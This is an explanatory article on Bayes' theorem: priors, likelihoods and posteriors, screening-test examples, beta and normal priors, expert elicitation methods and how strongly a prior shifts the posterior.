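# Bayes' Theorem and the Choice of Prior

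## What does Bayes' theorem say?

Bayes' theorem is a formula for the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, two years after his death. Statisticians use the formula to estimate unknown quantities from data, and philosophers use it in their accounts of how a reasonable person learns. To apply it, one needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. One also needs the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. The theorem does not supply the prior, and people have argued about how to choose it for most of the formula's history.

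### Credence and conditional probability

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person may have a higher credence that a train will come than that it will be on time. Credence differs from physical chance. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, but Mary mistakenly believes it is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5.

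Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. No credence is negative, a proposition that must be true has a credence of 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain tomorrow and 0.30 in no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1. Bayesians, who model belief this way, mostly think rationality requires coherence, partly because incoherent credences can commit a person to bets that lose money whatever happens.

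The other notion the theorem needs is conditional probability. The probability of H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

The probability of A given B can differ greatly from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with mortality figures. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 16.6 million were 75 or older. Some 2.4 million Americans died that year, including 1.36 million from the older group. The probability that a randomly chosen American died, given that he or she was 75 or older, is therefore 1.36/16.6, or about 8%. The probability that the person was 75 or older, given that he or she died, is 1.36/2.4, or 57%.

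As a credence, P(H | E) is a person's confidence in H supposing that E is true, whether or not she ever learns E. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum describes this as setting aside one's actual opinion about E, temporarily adding E to what one takes to be true, and judging H on that basis.

### The theorem and its parts

The theorem follows from the definition in two lines. Write the probability that H and E are both true in each of the two possible ways:

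P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H)

Then divide the last two expressions by P(E):

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before one takes the evidence into account. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. With only H and its negation to consider, the average is

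P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)

and with more hypotheses the sum has one term for each. The prior thus enters the formula twice, once in the numerator and again inside this average.

The word "likelihood" is easy to misread because in ordinary English it means the same as "probability". Here it means the probability of the data given a hypothesis, with the data held fixed while the hypothesis varies. The likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to 1, and a hypothesis can have the highest possible likelihood and still be hard to believe. For example, if a coin from one's pocket is tossed once and lands heads, the hypothesis that it has two heads has a likelihood of 1, but it is still improbable because two-headed coins are rare.

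The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theorem "a mathematical triviality". It is useful because the probability of data given a hypothesis is usually easier to find, and less a matter of opinion, than the probability of a hypothesis given data. For example, researchers can count how often a test comes out positive in people who have a disease, but a patient who tests positive wants to know how likely they are to have the disease.

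### A screening test

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, gave 160 gynaecologists a problem of this kind at the start of a training session. In the problem, 1% of women in a region have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9% of those who do not (the false positive rate). The doctors had to give the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

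The prior probability of cancer is 0.01, and the likelihood, which is the probability of a positive result given cancer, is 0.90. The marginal likelihood, which is the overall probability of a positive result, is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0981. The posterior probability of cancer given a positive result is therefore 0.009/0.0981, or 9.2%. Of the gynaecologists, 60% put it at 80% to 90%, and 19% put it at 1%.

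The most common answer is close to the test's sensitivity, as if the probability of a positive result given cancer were the same as the probability of cancer given a positive result. Psychologists call this error the base rate fallacy. Counting people makes it much easier to avoid. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or 9.2%, have cancer. By the end of the session, 87% of the gynaecologists could convert the probabilities to counts in this way and get the right answer.

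Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students two problems before any training. About a third solved the problem stated in probabilities, while 68% solved the one stated in counts. Each problem appeared in only one format, so differences between the problems may explain part of the gap, but the result agrees with much earlier research.

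The same positive result gives a higher posterior if the woman belongs to a group in which 10% have cancer. Of 1,000 such women, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 900, 81 also test positive. The posterior is therefore 90/171, or 52.6%, so this woman is slightly more likely than not to have cancer, whereas the woman in the earlier example is probably healthy.

### The odds form

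A second way of writing the theorem makes the arithmetic easier and keeps the contribution of the evidence apart from that of the prior. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a probability of 7/12. Write out the theorem for a hypothesis H₁, write it out again for a rival H₂, and divide one by the other. The marginal likelihood is the same in both and cancels:

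P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For simple hypotheses, meaning those that fix the probability of the data and leave no unknown quantities, it is the ratio of two likelihoods.

A positive mammogram has a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.09, or 10. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99 and the posterior probability is 10/109, or 9.2% as before. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, a probability of 52.6%. A negative result has a Bayes factor of 0.10/0.91, about 0.11, and lowers a prior probability of 1% to 0.1%.

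Suppose she tests positive, then tests positive again on a second, independent test of the same quality. The posterior from the first test becomes the prior for the second. Odds of 10 to 99 become 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

The calculation assumes that the two results are independent given whether the woman has cancer. Among women with cancer, the first result must carry no information about the second, and the same must hold among women without it. The results are still related overall, because a first positive makes cancer more probable and so raises the probability that the next will be positive from 9.8% to 16.4%. Titelbaum gives the example of two newspapers that report the same baseball result. One report makes the other more probable, but for somebody who already knows who won, neither adds anything about the other. The assumption can easily fail in medicine. If some harmless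 feature of the tissue caused the first false alarm, it may well cause another. In the extreme case, where the second test always repeats the first, its Bayes factor is 1 and the probability of cancer stays at 9.2%.

People who disagree about the prior can still agree that the Bayes factor is 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biostatistician Richard Royall wanted a scientific account of evidence to go no further than the Bayes factor, since priors are generally unknown or personal. This keeps opinion out of the report, but it leaves the patient without an answer, because a factor of 10 is compatible with a probability of 9% or 53%, depending on the prior.

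### When the unknown is a quantity

Many problems do not come as a choice between two hypotheses. The unknown may be a parameter, such as a coin's chance of heads, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The prior is then a curve, called a density, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the parameter lies between them. With θ for the parameter and y for the data, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write the theorem as

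p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

For a continuous parameter θ, the formula is the same with an integral in place of the sum. The integral is the marginal likelihood. It does not depend on θ, so dividing by it only rescales the curve to give a total area of 1. Statisticians therefore often shorten the theorem to "the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood".

A single coin toss illustrates the theorem. Suppose the prior is flat, so that every value of θ has density 1, and the coin lands heads. The likelihood of each value is then θ. The integral of θ from 0 to 1 is ½, so the posterior density is 2θ, a straight line that rises from 0 at θ = 0 to 2 at θ = 1. The toss raises the probability that the coin favours heads from ½ to ¾.

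### The theorem and the rule for changing one's mind

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which is mathematics about probabilities held at a single time. Suppose that before a test, a woman has a 1% credence that she has cancer, a 90% credence that the test will be positive if she does, and a 9% credence that it will be positive if she doesn't. If she is coherent, her credence that she has cancer, supposing the result is positive, is 9.2%. The theorem does not determine what she should believe when the result arrives next week. She could read "positive", raise her credence in cancer to 50%, and adjust her other credences so that they are as coherent as the old ones.

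A separate principle, conditionalization, rules out the jump. Under this principle, when a person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H conditional on E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the change into steps. The probability of every possibility that E excludes drops to zero, and the remaining probabilities all grow by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. If one surviving possibility was twice as probable as another before, it still is. The reasoning is that E is true in both and so gives no reason to favour either.

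Conditionalization is a disputed norm. One difficulty is that evidence is not always certain. Suppose the printout is smudged, and the woman is only 80% sure that it reads "positive". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which averages her two conditional credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each reading is. This gives 0.8 × 9.2% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 7.4%. If she is certain that the printout reads "positive", Jeffrey's rule gives the same result as ordinary conditionalization.

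A harder case is Einstein's discovery in 1915 that general relativity entails a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory, though he had collected no new data to conditionalize on. Some Bayesians reply that he learned a new logical fact, that the theory entails the old observation. But on the usual understanding, a coherent person is already certain of every logical truth, so this reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Bayesian system. These objections apply to the norm of conditionalizing and don't affect the theorem.

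### Where the prior comes from

In the screening example the prior was a known frequency. *A 250-Year Argument* (Efron, 2013) describes another such case. A physicist whose sonogram showed twin boys asked Efron how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that one third of twin births are identical, which makes the prior odds 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time, so the sonogram has a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of identical twins, and the posterior odds are even. Efron comments that "Bayes rule wouldn't be controversial if we always had genuine priors."

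Even a genuine prior involves some judgement. In an earlier article, Efron called it a "leap of faith" to assume that the doctor's figure was both relevant and accurate, and remarked that one would feel differently if it came from just three earlier births. Similarly, the 1% figure for breast cancer describes the women of a region, but a woman with a lump, or with two affected sisters, belongs to narrower groups with other rates, so somebody has to decide which group to use. Still, data can settle much of the matter, and two doctors using the same registry will choose similar priors.

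Many hypotheses have no registry of past cases that could supply a prior probability. Nobody can rerun a presidential election a thousand times and count how often each candidate wins, and general relativity was not drawn at random from a population of theories of gravity. Frequentist statisticians, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome over many repetitions, do not assign probabilities to such hypotheses. Bayesians do, and this is where the controversy starts. It concerns a good deal of scientific work. Efron estimated in 2013 that perhaps a quarter of the papers in the applied statistics journal he edited used Bayes' theorem, and that most of those did not start from genuine prior information.

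Coherence governs how a person's credences must fit together, and conditionalization governs how she updates them, but neither determines which credences she should start with. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Suppose that someone has seen a hundred ravens in a valley, all of them black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology, whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black depends on her prior. If she began with some credence in each of many possible proportions of black ravens, her confidence will normally go up. If she began certain that the valley holds two hundred ravens, exactly half of them black, and she never counts the same bird twice, she must now be certain that the next one will not be black. In both cases her credences are coherent and she conditionalizes correctly.

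Subjective Bayesians accept this and hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians hold that a prior must also meet a norm of impartiality. The best-known such norm is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Statisticians usually use "objective Bayes" in a more practical sense, to mean choosing priors by a formal rule.

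## How is a belief written down as a prior?

The simplest prior is a single credence, and the traditional way to measure one is to ask about bets. If someone would pay at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is 0.3, and she should regard odds of 7 to 3 against rain as fair. The sure-loss argument for coherence relies on the same link between credences and prices.

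The price someone will pay for a bet is an imperfect guide to what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who so dislikes the anxiety of betting that she refuses even a cheap ticket on something she is very confident of. Large sums also distort prices, since most people would not pay $300,000 for a 30% chance of $1 million. One way around this is to offer a person two gambles with the same prize, which she wins either if it rains or if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100. If she has no preference when 30 of the balls are red, her credence in rain is 0.3. Her feelings about gambling don't affect the choice, because both options are gambles.

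### The beta distribution

A single number is not enough for a coin's chance of heads, θ. Two people may both have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads, one because she has tossed similar coins hundreds of times, the other because he has no idea which way the coin is biased. Only the whole density tells them apart. The usual choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

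θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

The likelihood of a run of tosses with h heads and t tails is θ^h × (1 − θ)^t, which has the same form. So a and b behave like counts of heads and tails that the person has already seen, and real tosses add to them. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1). After one head it becomes Beta(2, 1), whose density is the straight line 2θ from the earlier example.

| Prior | Centre (mean) | Prior sample size | Middle 95% of the probability | Whose opinion it could be |
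|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.025 to 0.975 | Someone who finds every bias equally plausible |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Someone with long experience of ordinary coins |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.003 to 0.34 | A doctor who expects a side effect in about one patient in ten, on slight evidence |

The mean, a/(a + b), gives the centre of the prior. Its strength is a + b, called the prior sample size because the prior carries as much information as that many observations. The centre and strength can vary separately. Beta(10, 90) has the same centre as Beta(1, 9) but ten times the strength, and it puts 95% of its probability between about 5% and 17%. The doctor with the weaker prior still allows a 1 in 512 chance that the side effect affects more than half of all patients.

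By convention, a Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b observations, so the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), counts as two. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) justifies this convention by noting that the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion, with weights a + b and the number of real observations. Someone who takes the flat prior as the starting point would instead count a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails. Beta(50, 50) would then stand for 98 imagined tosses rather than 100, so the choice hardly matters for a strong prior.

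A person who can state a mean m and a standard deviation s (the usual measure of spread) can find the matching beta prior from

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026), which introduces a software package for clinical trials, gives the example of an expert who expects 35% of patients to respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a beta prior with parameters a and b, the formula gives a + b = (0.35 × 0.65)/0.10² − 1 = 21.75, so a is about 7.6 and b about 14.1. The prior therefore carries as much weight as data from about 22 patients.

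Some opinions don't fit a single beta curve. Someone who thinks a coin is either ordinary or a trick coin with two heads needs a mixture of two priors, with a probability for each.

### The normal distribution

For a quantity that is not confined between 0 and 1, such as the average blood pressure of a group of patients, the usual prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean gives the centre, and about 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of it. Strength now depends on how much individual measurements vary. If they have a standard deviation of s, the average of n patients has a standard deviation of s/√n. A prior with standard deviation τ is therefore as precise as a sample of

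n₀ = s²/τ²

patients. Suppose blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 units, and a doctor's prior for the average has a standard deviation of 5. Her prior sample size is 400/25, or 16 patients. If she narrows the prior to 2.5 units, she is claiming as much knowledge as 64 patients would give her.

### Asking an expert

Few people can state their opinion directly as a distribution such as Beta(7.6, 14.1), so statisticians ask for easier judgements and fit a distribution to the answers. This is called elicitation. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains one widely used protocol, the Sheffield method, through a workshop he led in July 2014 for a British government project on future demand for health care. Five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

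The experts spent the morning answering practice questions and reviewing a dossier of the evidence, because people give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Then each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest values they considered plausible. A facilitator tests such a range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow.

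The experts next gave the median, a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then the quartiles, which cut each half into two equally likely parts. They only had to find ranges that seemed equally likely to them, and never had to name a probability.

The order of the questions matters because people's estimates stay too close to the first number they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. He randomized the order, and people who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. In the Sheffield method, the expert supplies all the early numbers herself, and she gives both extremes before the median so that the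 anchoring effects of the two extremes roughly cancel.

The facilitator can now fit a curve to the expert's answers. Suppose her median is 10 and her quartiles are 7 and 13. In a normal distribution the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the mean, so the standard deviation is 3/0.674, or about 4.4. The facilitator then tells her other probabilities the curve implies, such as a 5% chance of a value below 2.7 and a 5% chance of one above 17.3. If these seem wrong to her, she revises her answers or tries another family of curves.

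### Combining several experts

The five experts in the workshop disagreed, but the project needed one distribution. In the Sheffield method, they show each other their answers, argue, and then judge together what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They can do this without giving up their own views, and O'Hagan reports that his groups have never failed to agree on such a distribution.

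Even when experts agree on a probability, it may be hard to justify. The group settled on a probability of 0.2 that the rate would rise by more than 4%, though only one expert had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan recalls that the experts had reasons, but nobody wrote them down, and he accepts that readers will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

Experts can also give their priors separately, to be combined by a formula. A linear pool is a weighted average of their densities, while a logarithmic pool raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product. In an invented drug trial, Penn gives equal weight to two experts, one whose prior has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08 and another whose prior has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The linear pool has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.109, wider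 than either prior because it also includes the difference between their means.

Averaging the experts' stated limits instead can produce a range that every expert considers unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, which lies outside both.

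Roger Cooke's classical model, which Colson and Cooke describe in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), sets experts' weights by testing them. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone whose stated percentiles were right would do at least as badly by luck. For example, if three of ten true values fall outside her 90% ranges, that probability is 0.07, and if five do, it is 0.002. The analysts set her weight by multiplying this score by a score for how narrow her distributions are. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

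In a study of the damage done by species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, on matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Weighting the experts equally gave a combined distribution that scored 0.044, while Cooke's weighting, which kept only two of the nine, scored 0.928. This comparison overstates the advantage of Cooke's method because the weights were tested on the same 13 questions used to set them.

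In a fairer test covering 49 studies and 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies because they gave narrower distributions, even though their average accuracy on the held-out questions was somewhat lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. These results cover only calibration questions, whose answers are available. Nobody has randomly assigned a large number of real experts to different protocols and waited for the answers they were hired to estimate, so, as O'Hagan says, it isn't possible to tell which protocol is best.

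### How good are experts' priors?

Most people give distributions that are too narrow. In the studies that O'Hagan reviews, 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, perhaps as little as 65%. If the true values are normally distributed around an expert's estimates and only 65% fall inside her 95% intervals, her standard deviation should be about twice as large, and her prior sample size should be less than a quarter as large.

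Part of the gap may come from the studies themselves. Researchers tend to choose quiz questions with surprising answers, and a low hit rate on such questions doesn't prove overconfidence. People also seem to treat "95%" as a vague phrase. In a small experiment, O'Hagan asked some people for a time they were 95% confident a taxi ride to Heathrow wouldn't exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes. This is why the Sheffield method relies on quartiles and uses the extremes only to widen the expert's thinking. Cooke's method, by contrast, depends on the 5th and 95th percentiles.

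Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, looked for the cause in three experiments. They asked participants about quantities that vary, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia, and compared the answers with real data. The participants' distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones. They should have been wider, because the participants had only a rough idea of the real distributions and could have had the centre or shape wrong. The participants knew that their knowledge was poor but did not know how to include this in their answers.

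Expertise and practice do not reliably fix the problem. In the 33 applications of Cooke's method that Colson and Cooke analysed, only 87 of about 320 established specialists had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Economists who forecast for a living get regular feedback, yet according to The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024), a study of 16,559 of their forecasts since 1968 found that they were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. However, economists writing on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors up to a year ahead, though not beyond.

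Researchers have begun to ask language models for priors, with mixed results. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Widening the intervals by a factor learned from a sample of past errors largely fixed this. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, used models' estimates as the centres of priors in small statistical analyses. The estimates improved predictions on six of 18 test problems and worsened them on four. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the answers shared their errors.

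### Simulating data from the prior

It is often hard to tell from a formula whether a prior is sensible. A prior predictive check makes this easier to judge by showing what data the prior implies. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, uses it to simulate a data set, and repeats this many times. If much of the simulated data is absurd, the prior does not match what the analyst knows.

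If we simulate ten tosses of an ordinary coin under the flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable, so two simulations in eleven give all heads or all tails. Hardly anyone expects that of a real coin. Under Beta(50, 50) it happens about three times in a thousand, close to the two in a thousand for a perfectly fair coin. A vague normal prior can give even less plausible results. If the prior for the average height of a country's adults has a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 100 cm, about 4% of the simulated countries have a negative average height.

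The check is most useful when a model has many parameters, since priors that look harmless one by one can be extreme together. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a disease from twenty yes-or-no characteristics. Each one raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds by an unknown amount, and each amount has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That prior is moderate for one characteristic, but the sum of the twenty effects has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so roughly 30% of simulated patients have a risk below 1% or above 99%. Few doctors would accept that for an ordinary disease, but most would not have noticed the problem from the formula.

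The real data can later be compared with the same simulated data. The statistician George Box proposed calculating how often the prior would generate a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Penn applies an approximate version of this check to the expert who expected 35% of patients to respond. If 18 of 40 patients (45%) respond, the probability of a result at least that extreme is 0.43, so the result is unsurprising. A very small probability would mean that the prior and the data conflict, but it wouldn't show which was wrong.

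### Priors of 0 and 1

If a prior wrongly gives a hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1, no amount of data can correct it. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays there. A hypothesis that starts at 1 also stays there, because its negation starts at 0. By contrast, six independent pieces of evidence, each favoring a hypothesis by a Bayes factor of 10, raise its probability from one in a million to about one half.

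Cromwell's rule is the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the resulting advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for what is logically impossible or certain. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken." Bayesians disagree about whether the rule is a requirement of coherence or only good sense. Ordinary conditionalization breaks it, because a person who conditionalizes on evidence becomes certain of it and can never become less certain. Jeffrey's more general rule for updating avoids this.

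With a continuous parameter, the rule applies to ranges of values. Suppose someone spreads her prior evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, sure that no coin is more biased than that. If the coin then lands heads 900 times in 1,000, her posterior concentrates just below 0.6 and cannot move above it. Even a beta prior, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1, gives probability zero to any single exact value, including ½. Someone who thinks a coin might be perfectly fair therefore has to give ½ its own positive probability.

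The choice of curve can also give some values zero probability. The final curve in O'Hagan's workshop gave no probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness. He pointed this out, and the experts decided that such a fall was unlikely enough to ignore. That was reasonable for a forecast, but if the curve were used as a prior, no data could raise the probability of such a fall above zero. A logarithmic pool carries a similar risk, because a single expert who gives a value zero density rules it out for the whole panel.

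### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Under Cromwell's rule, people should leave some probability for every possibility, but they can only list the ones they have thought of. In the late nineteenth century, astronomers attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet or to matter near the Sun. None of them could have assigned general relativity a prior probability, because the theory did not exist yet.

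A common remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and give it a share of the probability. People tend to make that share too small. In an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which O'Hagan describes, some people divided probability among seven kinds of reason why a car might fail to start. Others saw only three of the seven, plus "all other problems". This second group gave those three more probability than the first group did, which left less for everything else. It helps to look for specific alternatives before setting the share, and to check how often similar lists have proved incomplete.

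A more serious problem with the catch-all is that its likelihood is unknown, because nobody can work out how probable the data would be if "something else" were true. The marginal likelihood that the theorem needs is therefore unknown too. The odds form partly avoids this problem, because it can compare two named hypotheses without the catch-all. For example, an astronomer could have concluded that an unseen planet was three times as probable as a cloud of dust without knowing how probable either was.

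One proposal for handling a new theory is to take its prior out of the catch-all and leave the ratios between the older hypotheses unchanged. If the planet had 0.5, the dust 0.3 and "something else" 0.2, the new theory might get 0.05, leaving 0.15 for "something else". This is not conditionalization, because the astronomer has learned of a new possibility rather than made an observation, and the size of the new share is again a matter of judgement. Knowing when to look for a new theory is harder in practice. Box's check can help, because data that would be very surprising under every named hypothesis are a reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

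## How far does the prior move the posterior?

The prior pulls the posterior towards itself, and the pull is stronger when the prior carries more information relative to the data. For some priors, a short formula gives the size of the pull.

### Adding up the counts

Suppose someone's prior for a coin's chance of heads, θ, is Beta(a, b), and the coin then lands heads h times in n tosses. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

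θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) × θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n−h) = θ^(a+h−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−h−1)

The posterior is therefore Beta(a + h, b + n − h), which she can write down without working out the integral in Bayes' theorem. Statisticians call a prior conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, as it does here. She gets the same posterior whether she updates after every toss or once at the end, because the total counts are the same.

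The mean of the posterior is (a + h)/(a + b + n), which can be rewritten as

posterior mean = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × prior mean + [n/(a + b + n)] × observed proportion

This is an average of what she expected and what she saw, weighted by the prior sample size and the actual sample size. The table shows this average for three priors from the previous section.

| Prior | Mean after 7 heads in 10 | Weight of the prior | Mean after 700 heads in 1,000 | Weight of the prior |
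|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 17% | 0.700 | 0.2% |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.518 | 91% | 0.682 | 9% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.400 | 50% | 0.694 | 1% |

After ten tosses, the three people still disagree about whether the coin favours heads. The probability that it does is 0.89 under the flat prior, 0.65 under Beta(50, 50) and 0.18 under Beta(1, 9). After a thousand tosses, all three are practically certain that it favours heads, and their estimates of the chance of heads differ by less than 0.02.

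Beta(1, 9) gives the estimate furthest from the data after ten tosses, but Beta(50, 50) does after a thousand. The distance between the posterior mean and the observed proportion is the prior's weight times the distance between the prior mean and that proportion. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 0.1, far from the observed proportion, but it counts as only ten observations and soon loses its influence. If the proportion of heads stays at 0.7, the posterior mean comes within 0.01 of it after 38 tosses under the flat prior, 590 under Beta(1, 9), and 1,900 under Beta(50, 50).

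### The same formula for a normal mean

For an average such as blood pressure, the weights are precisions. The precision of a normal distribution is 1 divided by its squared standard deviation. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let n patients, whose individual readings have a known standard deviation s, average ȳ. Then

posterior mean = (m/τ² + nȳ/s²) / (1/τ² + n/s²)

The posterior precision is the sum in the denominator. With the prior sample size n₀ = s²/τ², the formula becomes (n₀m + nȳ)/(n₀ + n), the same average as for the coin. Sosa and colleagues present a 1979 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker that extends this result to a large class of models. According to the theorem, only conjugate priors make the posterior mean a fixed weighted average of this kind within that class.

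The doctor's prior for average blood pressure had a standard deviation of 5 units, which gave it the weight of 16 patients. Suppose she expects 140 and 48 patients then average 132. Her posterior mean is (16 × 140 + 48 × 132)/64, or 134, with a standard deviation of 20/√64, or 2.5. If she is as overconfident as many experts and her prior should have been twice as wide, it should have the weight of only 4 patients, and her posterior mean would be 132.6.

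Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, argue that without an informative prior "the first observations are wasted re-learning what was already known." This is fair if the prior is roughly right. Over repeated samples, the doctor's estimate has a smaller average squared error than the sample average as long as the true value lies within √(2τ² + s²/n) of her prior mean. Here that distance is about 7.6 units, so her prior reduces the error if the true value is between roughly 132 and 148, and increases it if the value is further out.

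### When the prior and the data conflict

A weighted average gives odd results when the prior and the data are far apart. Suppose the doctor expects 140 and only 16 patients come in, averaging 180. The weights are equal, so her posterior mean is 160, with a standard deviation of 3.5. She is now confident of a value near 160, even though it is four standard deviations from her prior mean and four standard errors from the sample average, which makes it very improbable under either the prior or the data alone.

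This happens because the normal curve's tails fall so fast that the prior's pull grows without limit as the data move away from its centre. Sosa and colleagues point out that a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, can move the posterior mean at most a fixed distance from the sample average, however far away its centre lies. If the doctor had used a Laplace prior with the same centre and standard deviation, her posterior mean would have been about 173. For most data the two priors would give her similar answers, so she might never have thought about the tails.

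Data can also shift the weights in a mixture of priors. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a coin is ordinary, represented by Beta(50, 50), and puts the other 10% on the flat prior. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, her probability that the coin is ordinary is 92%, and her posterior mean is 0.530. After 700 heads in 1,000, that probability is 3%, because the flat prior made the result almost 300 times as probable as Beta(50, 50) did, and her posterior mean is 0.699.

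The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes mixture priors as a way to borrow results from earlier trials while borrowing less if the new data disagree. In one of its examples, a drug that succeeded in adults is tested in a small trial in children. If the analysts used the adult results at full strength as the prior, the drug would usually meet the criteria for success before any child had taken it, and the adult data would often outweigh the results in children.

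### Stable estimation

Many measurements do not require an exact prior. If the prior is nearly constant over the values that the data favour, and not enormous anywhere else, the posterior is almost the same as the one a flat prior would give. In *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) called this the principle of stable estimation.

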